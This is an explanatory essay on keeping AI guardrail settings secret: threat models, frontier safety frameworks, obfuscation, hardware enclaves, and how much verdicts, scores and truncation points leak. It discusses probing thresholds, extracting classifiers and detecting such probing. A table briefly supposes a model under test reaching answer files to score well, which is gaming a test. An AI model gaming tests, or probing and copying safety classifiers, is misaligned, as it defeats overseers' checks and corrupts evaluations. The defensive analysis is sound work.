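A guardrail's threshold is harder to keep secret from an operator that sends many requests. Suppose a hospital sends 20,000 requests a day and the guardrail refuses one in a thousand. The hospital collects about 600 refusals a month through normal use, and its staff can compare them with similar requests that passed. That many refusals would probably draw attention to an unknown user, but they are normal for the hospital, so deliberate probing from its account would be harder to spot.

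Finally, some operators own the hardware, which gives them access to the files and the physical machine.

### The attackers Anthropic planned for

Anthropic's 2025 report shows how one developer decided which adversaries to defend against, though mainly for a different secret. Anthropic built the security part of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, around the theft of model weights. It counts these groups as in scope:

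- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- basic insiders
- state-sponsored groups whose attacks are broad and don't single out Anthropic.

State-sponsored programmes that target the company specifically are out of scope, as are about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state are also out of scope. In this policy, a sophisticated insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. A basic insider has no access to those systems.

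Anthropic had changed this boundary the same month. In its version history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that the text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until an amendment of 14 May 2025 also excluded the other sophisticated insiders. After that change, an engineer acting alone, with permission to request access to the weights, was outside the standard. The definition also leaves open whether a cloud host's administrators count as insiders. If they do, those who can reach the weights are out of scope too.

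The policy excludes the strongest outside attackers on the grounds that the model should add little to the harm they can already do. This makes some sense for the weights of a model that mainly helps beginners, but not for an answer key, because a leaked key spoils the test no matter how capable the thief already was.

Neither list includes operators. That makes sense for model weights, which operators of a hosted model never receive. But operators are among the first parties to consider when protecting a threshold, so a developer can't reuse the ASL-3 list unchanged.

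Anthropic mentions only briefly that its wider security programme also covers intellectual property other than model weights, and it doesn't name thresholds or answer keys. Its live classifiers are language models with their own weights, but the report doesn't make clear whether the ASL-3 standard covers them. A customer who hears that a guardrail has "ASL-3 protection" should ask whether that includes the classifier's weights.

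Anthropic's requirements for outside hosts are more directly useful. Besides access approvals and code review, it asks partners for multi-factor authentication, role-based access, logical separation, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. These measures should make it harder to read a classifier's files. Anthropic also asks for integrity verification, which checks that nobody has altered the software or data and would help detect a changed threshold. Its monitoring of past conversations also runs in every environment, with some technical differences. All of this is Anthropic's own description of its requirements, so it doesn't show how well each host complies.

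A finished threat model can itself be a secret. Anthropic, for example, withholds the details of the weapons scenarios it considers most important, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. A developer could publish its list of adversaries but withhold the entries that describe a weakness it hasn't fixed.

### Safeguards in the 2026 frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between containment measures, which prevent theft or escape of the model, and deployment measures such as input and output filters, which prevent misuse. A guardrail threshold falls between these categories because it is part of a filter, but keeping it secret is a job for information security.

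The 2026 frameworks mostly leave that gap open. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends protecting model weights because someone who steals or alters them may be able to remove the safeguards. The company may also consider how likely its mitigations are to be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" when it judges the remaining risk of a release. The framework therefore recognises that someone may tamper with a guardrail, but this is a concern about integrity rather than about who may know the settings.

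OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets. It introduces the list with "including", so other assets may have the same protection, but it mentions classifiers only as monitoring tools. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, it said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August, so the company's position may change.

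Anthropic now worries about tampering as well as theft, and about its own leadership as well as outsiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, developers should guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to and including the chief executive. The 2025 standard left these insiders out. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't. The passages removed from Anthropic's public roadmap are the clearest sign that the company treats information about its safeguards as worth hiding.

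None of this proves that developers leave their thresholds unprotected. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, from 8% to 34% with a median of 18%, partly because many commitments were vague. When frameworks are this vague, the absence of a protection from the document is weak evidence about what a company does in private. An operator or regulator who needs to know whether a company protects its secrets has to ask about each one by name.

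### A hospital that uses a hosted model

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys access to a hosted model for its nurses and pharmacists, and patients can ask a simpler version questions on the hospital's website. Before the hospital signs the contract, its pharmacists write 200 dosing questions to compare several models, and they keep the answers to themselves. The developer and the hospital might fill in the table together as follows.

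| Secret | Adversary | Motive | Access | Harm if learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Patient on the website | A forbidden answer | Verdicts | Small: fewer wasted attempts |
| Threshold | The hospital | Fewer refusals | Verdicts, in bulk | Small, unless its new wording also helps harmful requests |
| Threshold | Thief with the hospital's account | Dangerous help under a trusted name | Verdicts, and what the developer told the hospital | Moderate: fewer refusals to give the thief away |
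| Classifier parameters | Technician at the cloud host | Money | Files, physical machine | Large: buyers can practise in private |
| Threshold | Ordinary employee of the developer | A grudge, or carelessness | Internal documents, perhaps logs | Small |
| Classifier parameters | Privileged engineer at the developer | Money, or pressure from others | Files | Large, and the engineer could also alter them |
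| Classifier parameters | State service | Unnoticed misuse | Files, through hacking or recruitment | Large |
| Answers to the dosing test | The developer | Winning the contract | Logs, with the questions but not the answers | Large: the hospital may buy a worse model than it thinks |
| Answers to the dosing test | The model under test | Training that rewards high scores | Files, if it can reach them | Large, for the same reason |

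The ratings are judgements, and another team might reasonably choose different ones, but they suggest where to focus effort. Learning the threshold causes little harm in most rows, and the hospital can estimate the threshold's effects anyway. The developer might do better to protect the classifier's files and the hospital's account than to argue about whether the hospital may know the threshold. The hospital is responsible for the two rows about the dosing test, since it wrote the test and holds the answers.

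### The same hospital with its own servers

If the hospital decides that patient data must stay in the building and installs the model and its guardrail on its own machines, six of the nine rows change.

| Adversary | With the hosted model | With the hospital's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Verdicts | Files and physical machine, so it can read and change the guardrail |
| Thief | Uses the hospital's account | Breaks into its network and may copy the files |
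| Cloud host | Files, physical machine | Drops out, unless it still stores the developer's own copy |
| State service | Has to get at the developer or its host | Can attack the hospital instead |
| The developer, as the hospital's rival in the dosing test | Sees the questions in its logs | Sees nothing the hospital doesn't send |
| The model under test | Runs on a different network from the answers | May run on the same network as the answers |

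The patient on the website still sees only verdicts, and the developer's two insiders still have the same access as before, because the developer keeps the originals.

The hospital's own row changes most. Its administrators may not want to steal anything, but one of them might raise the threshold after a week of frustrating refusals, and the developer might not find out. The developer also loses the logs that would have shown an attack in progress. Unless it has a technical way to prevent access to the files, it should assume that a thief may get the threshold and the classifier too, since a hospital is unlikely to guard them as closely as a company whose business depends on them.

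The move's one benefit for the dosing test is that the hospital can try a new version of the model without showing the developer any of the questions, provided it keeps the answers off any machine the model can reach.

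## Stating what secrecy software can give

A hospital that asks who can read its guardrail's settings may get the answer "our guardrails are confidential". This could be true of a patient on the hospital's website and false of an administrator in its server room. To make the claim checkable, the developer can fill in a standard form:

*Against adversary A with access X, for time T and Q queries, secret S stays unknown except for L bits.*

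A, X and S come from the threat model. T is how long the adversary keeps trying, and Q is how many requests they can send. L is how much they learn despite the protection, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. If a threshold has eight plausible values, three such questions are enough to find it, so a claim that allows three bits of leakage offers that threshold no protection.

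Cryptographers define security in a similar way. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, call two kinds of data (T, ε)-indistinguishable if no attacker with a running time of roughly T can tell them apart with an advantage above ε:

|Pr[A(x) = 1] − Pr[A(y) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Here x is a sample of one kind of data, y is a sample of the other, and A outputs 1 when it guesses the first kind. An attacker who guesses "first kind" for 51% of the x samples and 50% of the y samples has an advantage of 0.01. The time limit matters because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

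The form for guardrails counts bits instead, because guardrail settings tend to leak gradually. It is also less rigorous, because a developer will usually have to estimate L from tests, whereas cryptographers can derive ε from a stated assumption.

Here is "our guardrails are confidential" rewritten for one adversary and one secret.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| A, the adversary | A customer of the hosted service, or a thief using the customer's account |
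| X, the access | Pass or refuse for each request |
| T, the time | 90 days |
| Q, the queries | 1.8 million (20,000 a day) |
| S, the secret | The exact parameters of the output classifier |
| L, the leakage | At most 1.8 million bits |

The customer can now check, for example, whether the service stops an account at 20,000 requests a day. The developer needs separate claims for the threshold, the cloud host's technicians and its own engineers, and some will be weaker than others.

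### Hosted: the file can stay secret, the behaviour can't

The leakage figure in the table comes from counting the bits that responses can reveal. A plain pass or refusal reveals at most one bit, so 1.8 million of them reveal at most 1.8 million bits. An 8-gigabyte classifier takes up 64 billion bits, so the customer could learn at most about 0.003% of that amount. A refusal that names a category reveals more than one bit, as does the point at which the output classifier cuts off an answer, but even at ten bits per response the total would be about 0.03%.

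The counting argument is weaker if the developer built the classifier from a model that anyone can download, because an attacker then already knows a lot about the file. It is also much weaker for a probe, whose 188,000 weights take up only about 3 million bits. A customer sending 20,000 requests a day would receive that many verdicts in about five months, although turning them into weights would be difficult without the main model's activations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites research that extracted weights from deployed models, so a developer should test what its own responses reveal.

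Secrecy software cannot hide the guardrail's behaviour from the customer, who has to see it. Once the hospital has sent its 200 dosing questions, it knows which ones the guardrail refuses. It could also train a small model on the guardrail's past verdicts to predict future ones. A million verdicts are far too few to reconstruct 8 gigabytes of parameters, but they may be plenty for a useful imitation.

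A developer can truthfully claim that customers can't read its classifier file, but it shouldn't claim that they can't work out what the classifier blocks, which is mainly what someone looking for a jailbreak cares about.

### Operator-run: the processor needs the real number

When the hospital installs the guardrail on its own servers, the developer may say that it encrypts the settings "at rest and in transit". Encryption at rest protects files on a disk if someone steals the disk, and encryption in transit protects files crossing a network if someone taps a cable.

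An ordinary program has to decrypt the threshold into the computer's memory to check whether a score exceeds 0.70. It also has to decrypt the classifier's parameters there so that the processor can multiply them. An administrator who controls the operating system can pause the program and copy the decrypted values from memory, or alter the program so that it writes the parameters to a file. If the developer sends the decryption key over the network each time the program starts, the administrator only has to wait for it to arrive.

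Developers can make a secret harder to extract by scrambling the code, splitting up the key or stopping the program when someone tries to inspect it. But these measures run on the administrator's machine too, so the administrator can study and remove them. They only delay extraction, and a developer describing them honestly would estimate for how long.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but the result is also encrypted. The hospital's server would have to get each pass-or-fail result from the developer, who holds the secret key. Bicakci also considers the method impractical for large language models at present, by several orders of magnitude.

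Apple's NeuralHash is a well-known example of a model hidden on devices that other people owned. In early August 2021, Apple announced a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse on iPhones. Its NeuralHash model turned each image into a short fingerprint, called a hash, to compare with the hashes of known images. A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found the model already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's software. According to iClarified's *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (2021), it was "hidden under obfuscated class names", meaning that Apple had given parts of the code uninformative names. Ygvar still exported the model and rebuilt it in Python.

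Ygvar published the details on 18 August. Within hours, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021), someone else claimed to have made a collision, a pair of different images with the same hash. *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reported early tests in which the hash survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. These results help anyone who wants to get an image past the system. Schneier also expected people to make harmless images that NeuralHash would classify as prohibited.

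Apple said the extracted version was out of date and wouldn't be used, according to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*. That may have limited the damage, but a newer version running on customers' phones would have been open to the same kind of extraction. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that the episode was unsurprising and changed little. That view is reasonable for a system whose safety doesn't depend on hiding the model, but extraction is a more serious problem for a developer that relies on keeping its classifier secret.

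Nobody publicly noticed the model until Apple announced the system, and it stayed secret for about two weeks after that. Uninformative names are weak protection, so the case doesn't show how long stronger scrambling would last. It does suggest that the lack of a known extraction is poor evidence that a file can't be extracted, because people may not have had a reason to look.

### What obfuscation can promise

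Stronger scrambling is studied as program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. The ideal result is a virtual black box, where anyone who has the program can learn only what they could have learned by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. If the developer could turn its guardrail into a virtual black box, the hospital could keep it on its own server and learn no more about it than a customer who could send unlimited requests to the hosted service.

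In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can scramble every program so that a copy reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. They constructed a family of programs that each hold a one-bit secret. Anyone with a working copy of such a program, however scrambled, can compute the secret efficiently, while someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can do little better than guess.

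Roughly, such a program reveals its secret when it receives a working copy of itself as input. Anyone who has a copy can therefore get the secret by feeding the program to itself, even if the code is scrambled, because a scrambled copy still works. Someone who can only reach the program over a network has no copy to send.

The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, and even if the new program may occasionally give a different output from the old one. Under common assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, it also holds for programs made of a few layers of simple units that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Early neural networks had much the same structure, so a developer can't assume that its classifier is too simple for the result to matter. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption schemes whose secret key anyone can compute from any program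 that encrypts with it.

But the theorem doesn't show that obfuscating a particular guardrail is impossible. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". Amit Sahai, who co-wrote the paper, later said in *Better Security Through Obfuscation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that people had overinterpreted the result and that many common kinds of software might still be candidates for obfuscation. A company that sells a tool for turning any program into a black box is promising something impossible. The promise could in principle hold for one specific classifier, but the company should have a proof for that classifier.

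Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is a weaker goal that avoids the impossibility result. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with limited computing time can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Earlier attempts to build iO relied on new assumptions, several of which other researchers broke. Jain and colleagues showed how, in theory, to build it for all programs of practical size, provided that four longer-studied mathematical problems are very hard to solve.

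Suppose one version of a guardrail refuses a request if its score is above 0.70. A second version doubles all the scores and refuses above 1.40. Both refuse exactly the same requests, so if they are the same size, iO would hide which one the developer wrote. In that narrow sense it would hide the number 0.70, but an attacker wants to know which requests get through, and iO would not hide that.

iO doesn't promise to hide everything else either. In theory, an obfuscator could replace each program with the shortest one that behaves identically and then publish it in plain view. Equivalent programs would all come out the same, as iO requires, but readers might learn a great deal from the result. (Finding the shortest program would take far too long in practice.) A developer that wants to hide a particular value inside a classifier therefore needs an argument for why the obfuscated version doesn't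 expose it.

Obfuscation takes too much computation to be practical for now. *Communications of the ACM* describes a 2016 attempt to obfuscate a program that outputs zero for every 80-bit input except one. It needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory and three minutes to run, and it used techniques that researchers now consider insecure. Sahai said the overhead of the scheme he built with Jain and Lin was too high even to estimate.

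Researchers have made progress since then, but from a very low starting point. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews one line of work on logical formulas that cut the size of the obfuscated program from about s^10.92 to s^5, where s is the size of the original. At s^5, doubling the original still makes the result 32 times bigger. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they made one step of the process at least 2^118 times faster. They still open their abstract, revised in June 2026, by calling iO "far from practical".

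PSE's *Machina iO*, a research plan from a team at the Ethereum Foundation, lists obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits as one of its goals for 2026. Sixty-four bits hold eight characters of English text, while a guardrail has to read whole conversations. Programs with very short inputs don't need iO, because a table of all their outputs reveals only their behaviour. Such a table has 1,024 rows for a 10-bit input, but would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for a 64-bit input.

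Boaz Barak, another author of the 2001 paper, is more hopeful about the long run. He told *Communications of the ACM* that other cryptographic methods had started out "almost comically inefficient" and improved by about 20 orders of magnitude. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also wants the technique to succeed but concedes that a secure, usable version is out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*.

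Even free and perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop a thief who copied the hospital's guardrail from practising on it in private.

### How an enclave keeps a secret

Hardware can protect a value in ways that software on its own can't. Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in *HOP*, used this to get around the impossibility result, with a design for obfuscating programs that relies on a trusted processor. The hardware that developers can actually rent or buy today is the enclave. If the developer wants to put its guardrail in an enclave on the hospital's server, the process described by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, would work roughly like this:

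1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. This arrangement is the hardware root of trust.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.
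3. As each layer of software loads, the chip or the layer below it computes a hash of it. These hashes are called measurements, and changing even one character of the software would change them.
4. The developer sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements, which is the attestation. Because the number is new each time, the hospital can't pass off an old report as a current one.
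5. The developer checks the signature, the random number and the measurements. If they all match what it expects, it sends the classifier and threshold, encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.

If an administrator changes the software to print the threshold, its measurements change and the developer never sends the threshold. The developer can also refuse old versions of the software with known flaws. The hospital can still switch the enclave off, so this arrangement doesn't guarantee that the guardrail stays available.

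A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. The developer knows this for its own software, but the hospital also has an interest in what runs next to its patients' data. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program with the same measurement. The developer can publish the code that loads the classifier and still keep the parameters and threshold secret.

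The main model has to be inside the enclave too, or an administrator could run it without the guardrail. The enclave's size and speed therefore matter.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the time needed to run the model on ordinary processors, and most of the remaining difference came from having no graphics processor. Newer graphics processors support enclaves directly, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of these enclaves at less than 5%. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that such enclaves couldn't yet span several graphics processors, which would rule out the largest models.

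### Who the developer has to trust instead

With an enclave, the developer no longer has to trust the hospital's administrators to leave the files alone. But it has to trust other people and things, and anyone who claims secrecy should name them.

The chip maker is the most obvious party that has to be trusted. If its certification keys leak, someone else can make a false attestation look genuine. Some of the chip's lowest-level software is also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it and have to take the chip maker's word for what it does. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud host and the chip maker won't work together against the customer, but sometimes they are the same company. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves on Amazon's cloud, and they acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust Amazon.

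Schnabl and colleagues point out that using enclaves from several manufacturers improves integrity, because people who check a result can pick the attestation they trust. But it also weakens confidentiality, because every enclave holds a copy of the secret and a flaw in any one of them can leak it.

The developer also has to trust all the software inside the enclave, from the operating system to the program that runs the classifier. A genuine chip will attest to software even if it has a security flaw. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the attestation. Secrets can also leak through the guardrail's normal outputs. Schnabl and colleagues note that their system doesn't prevent extraction of the model through its prompts.

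Finally, someone has to keep attackers away from the machine itself. Schnabl and colleagues mention attacks based on memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. In 2025, academic researchers built cheap devices that sit between a server's processor and its memory, and used them to extract data from enclaves and, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack.

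A stolen signing key can do more damage than a single opened enclave. Its holder can sign a false report that approved software is running on a genuine chip, and the developer may then send its secrets to an unprotected machine. The developer can reject reports signed with that key, but only once it learns about the theft.

These attacks also make the descriptions of enclaves above look too strong. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider who physically inspected the memory couldn't recover the data, and Schnabl and colleagues write that memory encryption thwarts even physical attacks. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, where they list protection against physical tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

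The location of the server therefore matters. An outsider has to get past the host's guards and cameras to reach a server in a cloud data centre, but in the hospital's server room, the administrator the enclave is supposed to keep out may have the key to the door. An enclave there should stop a frustrated administrator with ordinary tools, but the developer shouldn't expect it to stop a state service that has recruited an administrator.

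### A secret guardrail can still be a bad one

Keeping a guardrail secret doesn't show that it works, since a developer could hide a useless threshold of 1.00 from everyone. Somebody has to test the guardrail to find out how accurate it is.

Secrecy also doesn't show that the guardrail is the same as last month. An engineer with access could loosen it overnight, and a customer who can't read the settings would have trouble noticing. Attestation can help, but only for what the chip measures. If the enclave loads its threshold from a separate file after starting, someone may be able to edit that file without changing the software's measurements. The developer should have the enclave either include a hash of the threshold file in its signed report or accept only a file with the developer's signature and a current version number.

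Bicakci draws the same distinction in a design for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to hide its scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor their applications to it, while applicants want proof that the agency used the rubric it said it would. The enclave signs a record that links hashes of the application, the model and the rubric to the resulting evaluation. An auditor can use this record to check that nobody swapped the rubric or altered the score afterwards. The record can't show that the rubric was fair or that the model scored the application well.

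The table lists the claims a developer could make to an operator in each kind of deployment. A "sound enclave" is one whose chip, software and physical site all resist the adversary named in the claim.

| Claim | Hosted | Operator-run, ordinary software | Operator-run, enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can't read the classifier's exact parameters | Holds if responses reveal little beyond pass or refuse | Fails | Holds with a sound enclave, under the same condition |
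| The operator can't read the exact threshold | Holds for the stored value, but the operator can guess it from a short list | Fails | Holds with a sound enclave, but guessing is just as easy |
| The operator can't learn which requests the guardrail blocks | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The developer can see attempts to probe the guardrail | Holds if it keeps and reads its logs | Fails | Holds only if the enclave limits or reports requests |
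| The cloud host can't read the parameters | Depends on the host's own controls, or on a sound enclave | No cloud host | No cloud host |
| The operator can't change the threshold unnoticed | Holds if the developer controls the setting | Fails | Holds with a sound enclave that also checks the threshold file |
| The guardrail is accurate because its settings are secret | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Nobody has changed the guardrail because its settings are secret | Fails | Fails | Fails |

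## Limiting what a hosted guardrail reveals in use

In a hosted deployment, the hospital learns about the guardrail only from the replies to its requests, so the developer can estimate the leakage by adding up what each reply reveals. The developer should assume that attackers know the many methods researchers have published for getting around guardrails, but it still controls how much feedback attackers get while adapting those methods to its system.

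### What each reply gives away

A two-decimal threshold has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits (log₂ 101), so it is about as hard to guess as a one-character password.

If the service returns scores, callers can find the threshold quickly. In the invented examples from the first table, the service allows the historian's question, which scores 0.66, and refuses the pharmacist's, which scores 0.74. Anyone who sees both replies knows that the threshold is between 0.66 and 0.73. The two replies reduce the possible thresholds from 101 to eight, leaving three bits of uncertainty, and three more requests with suitable scores would identify the exact threshold.

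Callers who see only verdicts can't work out the threshold, because doubling both the threshold and every score would leave the verdicts unchanged. They can still find out which requests pass, which matters more to them. So the main benefit of withholding scores is that refused callers can't tell how close their requests came to passing.

A verdict also reveals less than one bit in ordinary use. If the guardrail refuses a share p of requests, each verdict reveals on average

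H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This reaches one bit only when p is a half. The hospital's guardrail refuses one request in a thousand, so each verdict reveals about 0.011 bits. Its 20,000 daily requests reveal about 230 bits, far below the ceiling of 20,000. To learn at the maximum rate, a caller has to send requests that the guardrail refuses half the time, 500 times the hospital's normal rate, which the developer should be able to notice. An attacker can hide a few probes in normal traffic, but then learns slowly.

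Replies can contain more than a verdict. The second column below gives the most that one reply could reveal through each kind of detail.

| What the caller sees | Bits per reply, at most | What honest operators lose if the developer hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or refuse | 1 | Can't be hidden from them |
| Pass, or refuse with one of eight categories | 3.2 | They can't tell which rule they ran into |
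| Score to two decimal places | 6.7 | They can't tell a near miss from a clear refusal |
| The point where a 1,000-token answer stops | 10 | They wait longer, because the system has to check text before showing it |

Returning a category with each refusal seems worthwhile. It adds at most three bits per refusal, or about 60 bits a day for the hospital, and the pharmacist can see whether to rephrase a question about drugs or one about computer security. Scores are harder to justify because they come with every request, including those that pass. Anthropic's documented refusals include a category but no score.

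The point at which a guardrail stops an answer also leaks information, and this is easier to overlook. The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe checks tokens in batches while the model writes. With batches of 50, a 1,000-token answer can stop at only 20 places, which reduces the leakage from 10 bits, if every token were checked separately, to about 4.4. But the user may see most of a harmful batch before the classifier has checked it. The system can prevent this by holding each batch back until it is checked, but then the text arrives in bursts. Delays can leak information too, because if the second stage of a cascade makes replies noticeably slower, callers can tell when the first stage found a request suspicious. A developer should measure this delay before claiming to reveal "only verdicts".

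### Copying a classifier from its answers

Researchers call it model extraction when someone sends a model many requests and uses the answers to build a copy. With exact scores and a simple enough model, this takes only school algebra. A logistic regression gives an input x the score

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w is a list of weights and β is a constant. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each reply provides one linear equation. A model with three inputs has three weights and one constant, and four well-chosen requests are enough to solve for all of them.

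Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, made near-perfect copies of logistic regressions, neural networks and decision trees this way, using the public services of BigML and Amazon. They also found that a service that returned no scores could still leak enough for someone to make a harmful copy. Returning scores was normal at the time, and according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise ones.

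This old result still matters for guardrails because a linear probe has the same form as a logistic regression. Solving for the weights of a probe with 188,000 of them would take about 188,000 exact scores, which is nine or ten days of the hospital's traffic. The hospital can't do this with a closed model because it never sees the activations that the probe takes as input. If the developer built its service on a model that anyone can download, an attacker could compute the activations, so returning the probe's raw score would be a serious mistake.

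Large language models have too many parameters for anyone to solve for all of them, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a service can still leak part of one. The simplest response they discuss is to remove logit bias, a setting that lets callers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Customers use it to control what a model writes, so a provider might instead only let them ban tokens. A provider could also alter the model's last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. An optional setting on a guardrail may likewise leak more than the answer does, so a developer should review every field the guardrail returns and every setting it accepts.

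Attackers today mostly copy a model's behaviour instead of its parameters. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) calls this functionality extraction and treats it separately from attacks that recover training data or hidden prompts. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six functionality extraction methods under the same conditions, each sending 1,000 requests to a 70-billion-parameter model and training an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers.

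The copies scored between 55.8% and 61.1% on average across six standard tests. These scores don't measure how much the copies learned, because the smaller model could already follow instructions and the main comparison omits its score before training. Increasing the number of requests from 100 to 10,000 left one method's accuracy about the same, improved another's slightly and reduced the other two's. A rate limit may therefore do little against this kind of copying, especially since the hospital sends 1,000 requests in a little over an hour.

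A guardrail gives an attacker less to work with than a chatbot does, because its verdicts contain no text to imitate. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from an experiment with a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A copy made from the classifier's answers agreed with the original on 78% of new reviews, where random guessing would agree on about half. A copy of a guardrail that disagreed with the original on about one request in five would be a poor replacement, but it could still help an attacker discard hopeless prompts before sending anything to the developer.

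### Limiting and watching accounts

Rate limits usually count requests, but a limit on refusals controls leakage more directly. Suppose the developer lets the hospital send 20,000 requests a day but pauses the account for review after 100 refusals. The pattern of verdicts can then reveal at most about 900 bits a day instead of 20,000. The hospital normally gets 20 refusals a day, well below the limit. A toxicology laboratory might reach 100 by midday, so it would need a higher limit. Because the limit applies to each account separately, an attacker with fifty accounts could collect 5,000 refusals a day.

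A test by Anthropic suggests that limiting feedback slows attackers down. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automated grader. A real attacker wouldn't have that grader, though an expert could judge the answers without it.

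Developers can also look for probing in the requests themselves. Liu, Guo and Dong's detector converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of 1,500 recent requests with batches of ordinary past traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

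If both batches contain the same mix of requests, the result is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than 95% of the results from comparing ordinary batches with each other.

In their tests, it raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the requests came from an attacker, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth did, and 59% of batches in which a twentieth did. Batch size mattered a lot, and in a separate test with batches of 100, it caught only 1.2% of those in which a twentieth of the requests came from an attacker. The hospital fills about 13 batches a day, so at a 0.3% rate it would cause a false alarm roughly every 25 days. A developer with a thousand such customers would have about 40 false alarms to investigate every day.

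The detector also depends on a clean sample of past traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 5% of that sample with attackers' requests, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%, and the detector missed nearly all the batches in which 5% of the requests came from an attacker. If an attacker has been a customer for a year, the sample may already include their requests.

Later results are less encouraging. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the same detector, it recognised an attack that generated its own questions from templates, but it could hardly distinguish ordinary traffic from an attack that took its questions from public collections. They also tested PRADA, an older detector that Liu, Guo and Dong had found unreliable on text. In its original form, PRADA did no better than chance, raising alarms on 51.6% of ordinary users and 49% of attackers.

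These detectors look only at the requests, but a guardrail's developer also has the scores. The developer could count how many of an account's requests score within 0.05 of the threshold, or how often a refusal is followed by a similar request with a slightly lower score. A pharmacist rephrasing a question would produce the same pattern on a small scale, so such a count is a better reason to review an account than to close it. These counts would probably work better against threshold probing than a detector designed to catch people copying chatbots, although none of these tests measured that.

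### Combining and retraining classifiers

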